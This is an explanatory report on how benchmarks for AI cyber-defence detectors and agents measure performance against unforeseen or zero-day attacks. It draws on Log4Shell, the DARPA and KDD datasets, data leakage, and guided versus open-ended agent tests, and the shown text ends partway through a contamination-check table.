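# Benchmarking AI for cyber defence against unforeseen attacks

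## What counts as an unforeseen attack, and what does a benchmark measure?

AI systems for cyber defence search a computer network's traffic, files and logs for signs of attack, and some also investigate what they find. Researchers compare these systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, data, correct answers and scoring rules. Because somebody has to write down the correct answers, nearly all the attacks in a benchmark are ones that somebody already understands. Defenders also face unforeseen attacks, meaning attacks that the system's training did not cover and the benchmark's builders did not anticipate. These may do the most harm, since nobody has prepared for them. How far a good score on familiar attacks carries over to unforeseen ones depends on what the score counts and on what exactly is new about the attack, which the popular label "zero-day" tends to obscure.

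### Systems, benchmarks and scores

Many of the systems tested are detectors, which label network traffic, files or log events as malicious or harmless. A traffic classifier labels connections between computers, using features such as their duration and the number of bytes sent each way. A malware detector labels programs and documents. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021) describes two ways machine learning helps. An intrusion detector can learn a baseline of normal network activity and flag departures from it, which is called anomaly detection. A malware detector can find deeper patterns that malicious programs share, and so may catch a program that nobody has seen before.

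Agents are a newer kind of system, in which a language model works in steps with tools. Given an alert about a strange login, an agent might search the logs for the account involved, see which other machines the account accessed, and write up what happened. Defenders use the word "telemetry" for the logs and sensor records that an agent searches.

A benchmark for any of these systems starts from data, which may be recorded traffic, a collection of files, or the telemetry of a real or simulated incident. If the system needs training, the benchmark's builders split the data and keep one part for the test. They set a task, such as "label each connection" or "find the malicious events". They then write an answer key, made up of labels or checks for marking each answer right or wrong, and choose a rule for calculating a score from the results.

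Suppose a test contains 10,000 connections, of which 100 are malicious. Five of those 100 belong to an attack family (a group of attacks that work in a similar way) that was absent from the training data.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, familiar family | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| Malicious, new family | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

Suppose a detector checks 100 malicious items and 9,900 harmless ones, and flags 90 of the malicious items and 99 of the harmless ones. Its detection rate, the share of malicious items it flags, is 90%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless items it flags, is 1%. More than half of its 189 alerts are still false, because harmless items are so much more common. Accuracy, the share of all items labelled correctly, is close to useless in this setting, because a detector that never flagged anything would score 99%,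 while this one scores 98.9%.

Most detectors give each item a suspicion score, and their owners choose the threshold above which an item raises an alert. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random malicious item above a random harmless one. Suppose two malicious items score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The malicious item scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a malicious and a harmless item, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scoring averages 0.5.

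The worrying case is the middle row of the table, where the detector missed all five attacks from the new family and still had a detection rate of 90%. Catching those five would have raised the rate to 95%, but so would catching five more attacks of the old kind. The usual measures don't distinguish between these two improvements unless the benchmark's builders report results on new attacks separately, which requires them to decide what counts as "new".

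### Five things that people call a zero-day

Strictly, a zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that attackers exploit before the product's maker knows of it or has a fix. The name refers to the number of days defenders have had to respond. Researchers who study detectors use the term for at least five different situations.

1. An altered version of a known attack. Hoffman recounts how researchers took apart a commercial antivirus engine and found that it strongly associated certain sequences of characters with harmless files. They attached such a sequence to a malicious file, and the engine let the file through. What the malware did had not changed at all.
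2. A known attack on a different network. Here the attack stays the same and its surroundings change. A detector that has learned one office's habits as "normal" may misjudge a hospital, where machines talk to each other at all hours.
3. A new attack family. A detector that has met only port scans and password guessing now faces, say, an intruder who smuggles data out inside requests for website addresses.
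4. Known behaviour that exploits an unknown flaw. The way in is new. Once inside, the intruder steals passwords and moves from machine to machine much as earlier intruders did.
5. An event outside everyone's model, which no defender, researcher or benchmark builder had seriously considered.

A detector may do well on one of these and badly on another, and improving it on one can even make it worse on another. Hoffman gives the example of a system that spots malware communicating with its controllers. Training it on disguised traffic can make it harder to fool with disguises, but may make it worse at spotting the same traffic undisguised. A single figure for "zero-day detection" could therefore rise even though the system had become worse at the kind of protection a buyer wanted.

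The situations also differ in how closely the attack resembles the detector's training data. Researchers call data out-of-distribution when it is unlike the training data. A new attack family is out-of-distribution almost by definition, but an attack that exploits an unknown flaw and then proceeds in a known way may not be, at least after the attacker gets in.

### Is it the flaw or the behaviour that is new?

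In *Zero Day Attacks*, Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju (2026) examined roughly twenty years of public records to find out which of these situations real zero-day attacks belong to. They combined 42 recent incidents they had collected from vulnerability databases and security firms with 380 records from Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-day flaws, and 892 from the ZERO-DAY-CZ database. Removing duplicates left 937 records. About 71% of these were memory-corruption flaws, which let an attacker overwrite parts of a program's working memory and often run code of the attacker's choosing. Another 19% were errors of logic or design.

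In the paper's own 42 incidents, the novelty lay in the flaw and rarely in what the attackers did after exploiting it. The paper therefore argues that much research on machine-learning detectors aims at the wrong kind of novelty. The detectors look for strange behaviour, but an attack is a zero-day because of the software flaw it exploits, which may produce no strange behaviour. The paper favours redirecting the effort to finding flaws before attackers do, and AI models have begun to find them in large numbers.

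The figure of 937 supports this argument less than it seems to. Both large databases include only flaws that attackers exploited before disclosure, so they exclude any attack that behaved in a new way but used no unknown flaw. The 71% figure covers the kind of mistake that let attackers in, not what they did next. Only the 42 incidents provide evidence about behaviour, and the paper selected them because they were zero-days. The paper also defines zero-day attacks to exclude new techniques used against known flaws. This definition is reasonable, but it settles part of the question in advance.

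Jibunoh and colleagues also did not run any detectors. They infer from patch dates (a median of nine days and a mean of 34 in one analysis) that many reported zero-day detections happened after disclosure. Patch dates show how long a flaw stayed open, but not whether or when an alarm went off. Still, the central observation is plausible, and the case they use to illustrate it is worth following in detail because investigators documented both the flaw and what intruders did with it.

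### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free software component that records what a program is doing, and developers have built it into thousands of products. In July 2013 its volunteer maintainers accepted a contributed feature that let the logger look up information through a Java service called JNDI. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an official US inquiry, this feature created the flaw known as Log4Shell.

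An attacker sends a server some text that it is likely to log, for example as part of a web request. The text contains the letters "jndi" followed by the name of a protocol and the address of a machine the attacker controls. Log4j reads the text, treats it as an instruction, contacts the attacker's machine, and may then fetch and run code from it. The attacker needs no password, and no user has to do anything. The flaw has a severity score of 10.0, the maximum, in the US vulnerability database.

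An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the Log4Shell flaw to the maintainers on 24 November 2021. The earliest exploitation that the Cyber Safety Review Board could establish began on 1 December, and it looked like someone testing the engineer's own demonstration. The flaw became widely known on 9 December, and a general fix followed the next day. Five days after disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare counted 400 exploitation attempts per second. Log4Shell is a common example of a zero-day, but it meets the strict definition only because attackers exploited it before the fix. As far as the Board could tell from classified and public evidence, nobody had used it before the maintainers knew.

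Jibunoh and colleagues argue against machine-learning intrusion detectors on the grounds that none reported the flaw in the more than eight years it sat in widely used software. But these detectors are designed to detect intrusions, and there is no confirmed intrusion through this flaw for nearly all of that time. The lack of reports shows that they do not find dormant flaws, but not whether they would have detected someone using one.

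Once attackers used the flaw, they mostly behaved in familiar ways. Microsoft, which tracked the attacks into January 2022, saw intruders install cryptocurrency miners, steal credentials with well-known tools and deploy ransomware. One ransomware operator that had earlier broken in through flaws in other products began using this one too. Some attackers also began to disguise the telltale text, for instance by wrapping parts of it in commands that change letters to upper or lower case, so that filters looking for a fixed pattern would miss it. Within weeks, the same flaw had produced two of the five situations above: familiar behaviour behind a new flaw, and altered versions of a known attack.

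### Could a behavioural detector catch it after entry?

The natural reply to Jibunoh and colleagues is that a detector doesn't need information about the flaw if the attacker's behaviour after entry is familiar. It can miss the entry and still detect the attack from that later behaviour.

One intrusion shows both the promise of this and the trouble with it. *Iranian Government-Sponsored APT Actors Compromise Federal Network, Deploy Crypto Miner, Credential Harvester*, an advisory from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, describes how intruders broke into a federal organisation in February 2022 by exploiting the Log4Shell flaw on an unpatched server. The flaw had been public for two months, so this was no longer a zero-day attack, but the steps after entry are the ones of interest. The intruders set the built-in antivirus to ignore the whole main drive and installed mining software.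 They moved to another machine through Windows' ordinary remote-desktop feature, harvested passwords with Mimikatz, a notorious password-stealing tool, and created an administrator account. CISA could match the steps to entries in ATT&CK, a public catalogue, maintained by the non-profit MITRE, of attacker tactics and techniques seen in real incidents.

A detector that covered the techniques in the catalogue had several chances to catch these intruders. If an intruder takes eight steps after entry, even a poor detector with a one-in-five chance of flagging each step has a chance of 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%, of raising at least one alert. This assumes that the eight chances are independent, but these intruders began by stopping the antivirus from detecting them. If the first step switches the detector off, the chance of an alert drops to one in five.

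Additional antivirus software stopped one attempt to copy passwords from a machine's memory, but the intrusion continued. CISA discovered it only in April, two months late, when a search of older traffic turned up contact with an address already listed as malicious. The intruders had used a string of textbook techniques before then without being detected.

Two cases provide better evidence that activity can reveal a flaw nobody knew about. While monitoring the Log4j attacks, Microsoft noticed activity that led it to a previously undisclosed flaw in Serv-U, a file-transfer product. Microsoft's *Silk Typhoon targeting IT supply chain* (2025) similarly reports that in January 2025 the hacking group Silk Typhoon was exploiting a zero-day vulnerability in Ivanti's remote-access software. Microsoft's analysts reported the activity to Ivanti, which quickly fixed the flaw. After a break-in, the group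 usually uses what Microsoft calls "common yet effective tactics", such as copying the directory of user accounts and stealing stored passwords. Microsoft selected both cases from its own successes, so they show that this kind of detection is possible but not how often it happens.

Catching the intruder later also works only if the attack continues after the exploit. Microsoft saw some attackers use Log4Shell to leak data directly, without installing anything, and in such a case the exploit is the whole attack. Jibunoh and colleagues add that some attacks look statistically normal throughout, such as those that bypass a sign-in service's checks; an intruder with a valid session looks like an employee in the logs.

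A behavioural detector could probably catch many zero-day attacks after the attacker has entered the system, though late and with no guarantee. To do this, it mainly needs to recognise known malicious behaviour and doesn't have to be good at detecting new kinds. A benchmark of known techniques therefore has some value as a test against zero-days.

Anomaly detection also looks more promising than Jibunoh and colleagues allow. Their argument conflates behaviour that is new to the world with behaviour that is unusual on a particular network. Cryptocurrency mining is a familiar use of compromised servers, but it is still unusual on a server that has never done it before. Even the Log4Shell exploit made servers contact outside machines that they had no ordinary reason to contact. An anomaly detector might well have flagged that, but only testing could show whether it would also have flagged too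 much harmless activity.

### Unforeseen by whom?

The remaining situation on the list, an event outside everyone's model, is popularly called a black swan. Taleb (2010), in *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to *The Black Swan*, defines the term by three attributes. The event is an outlier, because "nothing in the past can convincingly point to its possibility". Its impact is extreme. After it happens, people make up explanations that make it seem predictable in hindsight. A harmless event that no one expected does not qualify, because Taleb is concerned with heavy tails, patterns in which a few extreme events make up much of the total.

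A grey swan, in common usage, is an event that people know is possible but think unlikely. *Black Swans and Financial Stability* (Barth and Schreft, 2025) defines it more precisely as a large event that people know can happen but cannot put a probability on. A black swan is an event that people had not conceived of as possible. After a black swan occurs, similar events become grey swans, because everybody then knows that they can happen.

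Taleb argues that a black swan exists only relative to an observer. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were one for the victims but not for the people who planned them. Barth and Schreft reject this part of the definition because they want a category that policymakers can use. In their view, a known rare danger calls for better prediction and insurance, whereas an inconceivable one calls for a system that can withstand any kind of shock. That is a fair reason in financial regulation, but Taleb's relative definition fits security better, since an attack does not surprise the attacker. *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk* (Aven, 2015) offers a version that is easier to apply. It defines a black swan as an extreme event that is surprising relative to someone's knowledge, and it distinguishes three types: events unknown to everybody, events unknown to the person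 concerned but known to others, and events that people had considered but dismissed as too improbable. The last type overlaps with what others call grey swans.

By this standard, Log4Shell was unknown to most of the people it affected and partly known to a few specialists, so "black swan" overstates it. The Cyber Safety Review Board lists several public warnings about JNDI, including a 2016 talk at the Black Hat security conference that showed how attackers could use JNDI lookups to run their own code. Nobody seems to have connected this with a logging tool. The term "black swan" also implies extreme impact, which is debatable here. One US federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response, yet by July 2022 the Board had found less exploitation than many experts had predicted and knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure.

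An attack in a benchmark can be new to the model under test only, or to the benchmark's builders as well. Builders can easily arrange the first case by keeping a family of attacks out of the training data, since they already know the attacks and the correct answers. In the second case, somebody else has to supply the attack, and the builders need a way to mark responses without having written the answer themselves. An attack that is new to everyone cannot be in the test, because someone has to know about it before they can label it and add it to an answer key. By then, descriptions of it may well be in the training data of the next system tested.

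## Why do common benchmarks reward recognising known attacks?

The first large benchmarks for intrusion detectors, in the late 1990s, kept some attacks out of the training data, and the detectors did badly on those attacks. In much of the later research, most of the test attacks closely resembled attacks in the training data, and the reported scores were nearly perfect. This is partly due to what machine learning is good at, and probably more to how researchers divide their data and what they gain from a high score.

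### The first large tests included new attacks

In 1998 DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a comparison of intrusion detectors from six research groups. The organisers, at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, wanted data that anyone could use. As Lippmann, Fried and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, they first considered recording a real network. They decided against it because removing private information would have meant examining every email and file transfer, and because attacking a working network could have damaged it. Instead they simulated the network of an Air Force base, using software to imitate hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers, and attacked the simulation.

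The groups received seven weeks of labelled traffic for training, and later two weeks of unlabelled traffic for testing. They sent back lists of suspected attacks, which the laboratory scored. The test weeks contained 120 attacks, some of types that were not in the training weeks. At ten false alarms a day, the two best systems in each category detected between 63% and 93% of the old types on average. They detected fewer than 25% of the new attacks in two categories, denial of service (which overloads or crashes a service) and remote break-ins by outsiders.

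The other two categories were probes, which scan a network for weak points, and attacks that give an ordinary user full control of a machine. In both, systems detected new attacks about as often as old ones. Lippmann and colleagues attribute this to the new attacks resembling the old ones. The new probes used the same protocols, and many of the users who seized control still opened a command session with full privileges, which left a familiar trace. But a small change could hide an old attack. Most systems missed a known attack involving illicit downloads once the files were smaller. Almost all of them also missed a new attack that should have been easy to detect, which sent one user roughly 10,000 identical emails in a few seconds.

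MIT Lincoln Laboratory designed its 1999 evaluation mainly to measure how well systems detected new attacks. The evaluation covered 18 systems and more than 200 attacks of 58 types. According to the laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset* page, two of the three training weeks contained no attacks, so that anomaly detectors could learn what normal activity looked like. The developers therefore had warning that new attacks were coming and suitable data to prepare for them. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) still reports average detection rates of 72% for old attacks and only 19% for new ones. Every system missed all instances of ten attack types.

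If anything, the 19% overstates performance, because it comes from the best system in each category and the scoring ignored attacks that a system's designers had not meant it to detect. Some of the misses had little to do with learning. Many systems missed an attack on ARP, the protocol that machines on a local network use to find each other, because they did not monitor that protocol or did not check for duplicate replies.

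### What later researchers did with the data

KDD Cup 1999, a data-mining contest, turned the 1998 recordings into about five million connection records for training and two million for testing. The task description, which the UCI KDD Archive still hosts, warned entrants that the test data included attack types absent from training. The copy at OpenML also says that some experts thought most novel attacks were variants of known ones and that known signatures might be enough to catch them.

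The dataset then became the field's standard. Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022) report in *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that it was the only public dataset for learning-based network detectors for more than a decade, and that the many papers that trained and tested on it usually reported perfect performance. Such results are hard to reconcile with a test containing attacks that had defeated the best systems of 1998.

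One possible explanation is that some researchers never used the official test set. SCI2S's *KDD Cup 1999 data set*, a copy from a research group in Granada, is a single file of 494,020 records, about a tenth the size of the contest's training data. If the file was drawn from the training data, as its size suggests, a test set made by splitting it would contain none of the new attacks. It is unclear how many researchers did this. Others could keep training and test data separate, because NSL-KDD, a repaired version of the dataset, has a file for each.

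The official test set also had faults. Denial-of-service attacks make up 71% of it, according to the *KDD Cup 1999* page in a guide to such datasets by Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute. A detector could score well on these attacks and be nearly useless against break-ins. Fraunhofer FKIE also notes that the data contained many duplicates, which biased both training and scoring towards the repeated records. In the DARPA recordings on which the dataset was based, an accident of the simulation meant that attack traffic could often be identified by its "time to live" value alone, a counter that limits how far a packet can travel.

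Despite this, researchers kept using KDD Cup 1999. Chou and Jiang (2020), in *Data-Driven Network Intrusion Detection*, list 46 papers that used it for evaluation and 30 that used NSL-KDD, compared with 14 for the much newer CIC-IDS2017. Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues, in *A detailed analysis of the KDD CUP 99 data set*, describe KDD Cup 1999 as the most widely used dataset for evaluating anomaly detectors. They write that these detectors had attracted researchers because signature-based systems were weak at detecting novel attacks.

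Who scored the detectors also changed. In 1998 the research groups did not have the labels for the test data. Once the labelled data were public, the person who built a detector could also choose how to split the data for training and testing, see the test labels and calculate the score.

### Why machine learning favours the familiar

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson offered a five-part explanation of why so much academic work on learning-based intrusion detection had led to so few working deployments.

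"Outside the Closed World" observes that machine learning is better at finding things similar to what it has seen than at finding things that are different. A program that reads handwriting has examples of every letter, but a program that looks for new attacks has, at best, examples of normal activity, and has to treat everything else as suspect. This works only if the examples cover nearly everything harmless that could happen. Logicians call this a closed-world assumption, and real networks do not satisfy it.

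Errors also do more harm in intrusion detection than in most applications of machine learning, such as recommending books. A missed intrusion can cause serious damage, and each false alarm takes up an analyst's time. On a network with a million daily connections, a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces about 1,000 false alarms a day. The organisers of the 1998 evaluation considered a system almost unusable if it produced hundreds a day.

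Thirdly, network traffic varies a lot, even within one organisation and over short periods. A detector with a definition of "normal" broad enough to cover this variation can miss attacks that also fit the definition, while a narrow definition causes false alarms when there are harmless bursts of traffic.

An anomaly detector can correctly report unusual activity without establishing that it is an attack. Sommer and Paxson call this problem the semantic gap. Suppose a company installs a new backup server, which copies large amounts of data at night. A detector would correctly flag this as unusual, but the analyst needs to know whether it is dangerous. That depends partly on local rules, since file sharing may be normal in a student residence and forbidden in a bank.

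The last difficulty is that reliable test data are scarce, because organisations cannot easily share their network traffic. Researchers therefore rely on simulations and old public datasets, which give them no good way to tell whether they have overcome the other four difficulties.

Despite this argument, anomaly detection can work. In the 1998 evaluation, one anomaly detector caught all 22 attempts to seize full control of a Solaris machine, with slightly more than ten false alarms a day. It only had to learn the normal sequences of events for particular system programs on one machine, which fits Sommer and Paxson's advice to keep a detector's scope small. The first part of the argument matters most for benchmarks. A learning system will do well on a test that resembles its training data, and the way researchers split a dataset largely determines how close that resemblance is.

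### How a random split gives the answers away

Researchers usually make a test set by shuffling all the records and setting aside a fixed share, often 30%. This is sound when the records are independent, but records of network attacks seldom are. In a Slowloris attack, for example, the records look nearly the same because the attacker opens many connections to a web server and sends just enough data to keep each one open, until the server can accept no more.

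Suppose one such attack produces 1,000 records. A random 70/30 split puts about 700 in the training data and 300 in the test data, so the detector is tested on about 300 near-copies of records whose labels it has already seen. Small attacks are usually split too. If an attack leaves only ten records, the chance that they all land on the same side is 0.7¹⁰ + 0.3¹⁰, or about 3%. Researchers call this overlap leakage, because information about the test data has leaked into the training data. A system that only looked up the most similar training record would score very well on such a test.

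Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, measured how much difference this makes. The study first reproduced the usual method on CIC-IDS2017, a dataset of about 2.8 million simulated connections, then ran a stricter test that kept each attack campaign whole. It trained the detector on all campaigns but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each campaign. Where a dataset did not identify its campaigns, the study split the data by day instead.

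The results are F1 scores. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of alerts that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

A perfect detector has an F1 score of 1, and low precision or low recall lowers the score. The table gives the best F1 in each test for the simple task of telling attacks from harmless traffic.

| Test | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
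|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017, random 70/30 split | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| CIC-IDS2017, whole campaigns kept out of training | 0.801 | 0.474 | 0.596 |
| CIC-IDS2018, whole campaigns kept out | 0.870 | 0.686 | 0.767 |
| Corrected CIC-IDS2017, whole campaigns kept out | 0.989 | 0.912 | 0.949 |

On the original 2017 data, the apparent detection rate fell from nearly all malicious records under the random split to less than half under the stricter test. Leakage explains only part of this drop. The two rows also use different learning methods and settings, and some of the campaigns kept out of training used attack tools that appeared nowhere else. The lower score therefore partly reflects real novelty, as well as the loss of near-copies. The random split hid both effects, which makes it a worse test for unforeseen attacks than leakage alone would.

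### Wrong answers in the answer key

The corrected version in the last row exists because CIC-IDS2017 contains errors. The program that turned its recorded packets into connection records split some connections in the wrong places, and some records were mislabelled. In 2022 Liu and colleagues rebuilt the records from the raw traffic. Some categories shrank greatly. In the versions that Campos used, attempts to guess passwords on a website fell from 1,507 records to 73, and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page, fell from 652 to 18. Part of this reduction came from removing failed attacks.

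With the corrected data, the best F1 under the strict test rose from 0.596 to 0.949. The corrected labels may not explain all of the gain, because the new version also has more features and leaves out the failed attacks. Still, the result complicates the study's main conclusion, that near-perfect scores come largely from flawed evaluation, above all from leakage. With better data, a detector could score almost as high on a test without leakage as earlier papers had claimed. Campos gives no random-split score for the corrected data, so we can't tell how much of the original drop came from leakage and how much from bad records.

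More strangely, the labelling errors hardly seem to have lowered the random-split score. A detector that scores 0.997 against partly wrong labels is probably reproducing many of the errors. It can do this because its training data contains near-copies of the mislabelled records, with the same wrong labels. A very high score can therefore be a sign of a problem with the benchmark.

Better splitting alone does not create a test of new attacks either. Campos also tried UNSW-NB15, another popular dataset, which has all nine attack types in each of its four parts. Keeping one part out of training removes near-copies, but the detector has still trained on every type of attack in the test. On this easier test, the detector scored 99.3%, averaging its detection rate and the share of harmless records it correctly passed. When it also had to name the type of attack, its average detection rate across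 the types was only 38.2%.

### Shortcuts and other pitfalls

Leakage is one of several ways a benchmark score can mislead. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, looked for ten common pitfalls in 30 papers published at the four leading security conferences over the previous decade. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements. Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls.

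| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Share of papers affected, at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent real conditions | 90% |
| Data snooping | Training uses information that would not be available in practice | 73% |
| Inappropriate threat model | The researchers ignore attacks on the learning system itself | More than 50% |
| Lab-only evaluation | The researchers test only in a laboratory and do not discuss practical limits | More than 50% |
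| Inappropriate performance measures | The score hides what matters, such as false alarms | More than 50% |
| Label inaccuracy | Labels are wrong or change over time | 17% to 50% |
| Spurious correlations | The system relies on accidental clues | 17% to 50% |
| Biased parameter selection | The researchers tune the system using the test data | 17% to 50% |
| Inappropriate baseline | The researchers do not compare the system with suitable alternatives | 17% to 50% |
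| Base-rate fallacy | The interpretation ignores how rare attacks are | 17% to 50% |

These figures cover research from the 2010s, and the sample of 30 papers is small and was chosen partly for variety. The study is still useful for its examples of what detectors learn when a dataset contains a shortcut.

For example, Android malware researchers often collect harmless apps from Google's own store, while much of the available malware comes from Chinese app markets. Arp and colleagues trained a detector on such a mixture and found that it had partly learned to tell where apps came from. One of its five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google's store. When both kinds of app came from Google's store, the detection rate fell from 96% to 85%. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so reporting accuracy alone would have hidden most of the problem.

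Another example is Kitsune, an intrusion detector that calculates 115 features for each packet and feeds them to 13 small neural networks. Its creators had tested it on a recording of the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices, infecting household gadgets. Arp and colleagues compared it with a rule that counted packets in a ten-second window and raised an alarm if the count was unusually high or low. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless packets, Kitsune detected 88.2% of the malicious packets and the counting rule detected 99.6%. In the recording, all harmless activity seemed to stop when the attack began, and the attack itself was very conspicuous. This test therefore could not show whether Kitsune's complexity improved detection, although Arp and colleagues acknowledge that counting packets would not necessarily detect Mirai on a real network.

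If researchers mix old and recent malware and split the collection at random, the detector trains on programs that appeared after some of those in its test. This form of data snooping matters for unforeseen attacks because it gives the detector hindsight, which no defender has when a new kind of program first appears. Training on older samples and testing on newer ones removes this advantage, but only if the samples are dated correctly.

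### Borrowing attacks from other networks

One way to make a test less familiar to detectors is to use attacks recorded on other networks. Apruzzese and colleagues tried this with six public datasets. They trained detectors on one network's harmless and malicious traffic, then tested them on the same network's harmless traffic mixed with attacks from the others. This needed no new labelling, which is the expensive part.

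Detectors trained on CTU13, a dataset whose only attacks come from botnets, had an F1 of 0.98 on their own data. Their F1 fell to 0.80 on botnets from the wider collection and to 0.38 on denial-of-service attacks, drops that the original test had not revealed. Other detectors did surprisingly well, with those trained on a dataset with no botnets reaching 0.82 on botnets from elsewhere.

These figures probably overstate how well the detectors would perform against unforeseen attacks. Each system consisted of several detectors, one for each known type of attack. For every unfamiliar attack, the researchers first tried all the detectors on labelled examples of that attack and used whichever did best. A defender facing an unforeseen attack would have no labelled examples to guide that choice. The researchers also split the records in each dataset randomly 80/20, which risks the leakage described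 earlier.

A deeper problem is that the harmless traffic and the attacks come from different places, as the apps did in the Android example. When Apruzzese and colleagues trained and tested detectors on the attacks from other networks alone, F1 rose above 0.98 everywhere. This made them suspicious, because a detector might be recognising the foreign network or the recording equipment instead of the attack. For one botnet, they compared which features mattered most to detectors trained with harmless traffic from different networks. Most of these features differed between detectors, so they could not rule out such a shortcut. They suggest that network owners check by infecting some of their own machines with the botnet, but its control servers no longer existed.

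The method also doesn't test how well a detector performs on a different network's ordinary traffic, because the harmless records always come from the home network. Campos tested this by training on all of CIC-IDS2017 and testing on all of CIC-IDS2018, and then the reverse. The two datasets have similar attacks, made with largely the same tools, but different network layouts. The best F1 was 0.776 when training on the 2017 data and 0.459 when training on the 2018 data. Both are well below 0.997, and the paper calls this a sharp drop. However, 0.776 is slightly better than the 0.767 the best detector scored when trained on other campaigns from the 2018 data. Moving to a new network may sometimes lower F1 less than meeting a new campaign on the home network, although two datasets are not enough to establish that.

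### Who would choose the harder test?

Researchers have had alternatives to the random split for years, so ignorance only partly explains why they still use it. Apruzzese and colleagues complain that most earlier researchers aimed mainly to "outperform" previous methods on the same data. This confirmed only that a detector trained on a large dataset will detect the attacks in that dataset.

A researcher who tests a good detector on CIC-IDS2017 with a random split can report an F1 of 0.997, like many others. If the researcher keeps whole campaigns out of training, the same kind of detector may score below 0.6. Readers who compare the two numbers will think the second detector is much worse, and reviewers may ask why it should be published. The researcher could explain the difference or retest earlier methods in the same way, but both take work and neither produces an impressive score. Public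 datasets also save time. A researcher can download one in an afternoon, whereas Lincoln Laboratory spent between a week and a month developing each attack for its 1998 evaluation.

This can happen even when researchers are honest. Arp and colleagues surveyed the researchers whose papers they had examined, and 49 of 135 replied. All 49 agreed that their own paper might have at least one of the pitfalls, and 92% said that lab-only evaluations were common in the field. Yet the papers examined had discussed only 22% of the pitfalls found in them. Admitting a weakness in an anonymous survey is less risky than admitting it in a paper that reviewers could reject.

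In the 1998 evaluation, the organisers set the hard test and marked it themselves, so no group could gain by choosing an easier one. The overall report also left the groups' names off its performance curves, because its purpose was to show the state of the art and not to rank the entrants. A group could therefore miss most of the new attacks without the other groups learning of it from the report. By contrast, researchers who test their own detectors on public data publish the results under their own names, so they have a strong incentive to choose a test that makes those results look good.

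## How well do AI agents find attacks without hints?

The wording of an agent's task can give away much of the answer. In guided tests, the agent answers questions that reveal that an attack took place. The best agents now score 93.9% on one guided benchmark and 76.6% on another. In open-ended tests, the agent gets only telemetry and has to find the malicious events itself. On one such test, the best of five models flagged 3.8% of the malicious events. Much of this gap comes from differences in what the tests count and which models were tested. But open-ended search is probably also harder, because agents without a question to answer often stop searching too early.

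### What a question gives away

Suppose an intruder has used a stolen password to log in to a file server at night. A guided benchmark might include the question "Which account did the intruder use to access the file server?" The agent learns from this question that there was an intrusion, that it involved the file server, and that the answer is an account name. It can list the accounts that logged in to that server and pick the most unusual one. An open-ended benchmark would supply the same logs and require the agent to find any malicious events. The agent would then have to consider every machine, decide which unusual events matter and judge when to stop searching. Defenders facing an unforeseen attack are in this position, because nobody can write a question about an attack they haven't noticed.

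Multiple-choice questions give the model even more help, since the right answer is among the options. In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) criticises CyberSOCEval, a 2025 set of security reasoning tests, for largely turning an analyst's work into multiple-choice questions, so that the model doesn't have to extract evidence from raw telemetry. Such a test can still measure whether a model understands evidence that somebody else has found.

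*Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) provides some direct evidence that guidance helps. It introduces CyberTeam, a benchmark that divides a defender's work into 30 tasks and leads the model through them in a set order. Models did better this way than when they reasoned freely. This guidance is fair to include in a test, because a company could sensibly build the same kind of sequence into its own product. But people design these sequences from experience with past attacks, and a new kind of attack may require steps that nobody included.

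A buyer can't tell from the label "cyber defence" which kind of test produced a score, or whether the test involved an intruder. The Cyber Index that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in September measures how well agents find and fix vulnerabilities, so an agent could score highly without ever having looked for an intrusion. The security company GreyNoise, by contrast, tested 46 models on detecting malicious traffic and files and on working out what happened in an attack.

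### A guided investigation

BOTS v1 is a public dataset from Boss of the SOC, a competition for human analysts run by the software company Splunk. A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches an organisation's network. The data cover a website defacement and a ransomware attack on the fictional company Wayne Enterprises. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave agents the competition's 31 scored questions, worth 10,300 points. The agents could search the logs, look up who owned a web address and run a few web searches, which were filtered to keep out published solutions.

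The format helped the agents considerably. For 23 of the 31 questions, they received earlier questions from the investigation with the correct answers. After a wrong answer, an agent got a hint, lost points for it, and could try again. Kassianik and colleagues acknowledge that this format is closer to following up an investigation than to starting one.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 93.9% of the points. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered slightly more questions correctly (97.8% against 96.8%) but earned 91.4% of the points, presumably because it used more hints or missed questions worth more points.

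The dataset has been public since 2017, so models may have seen the answers in training. To check, the researchers asked the questions again without the logs or any other tool, once with the earlier answers supplied and once with the question alone.

| Model | No tools, question alone | No tools, earlier answers supplied | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.0% | 74.8% | 93.9% |
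| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.4% | 39.3% | 92.1% |
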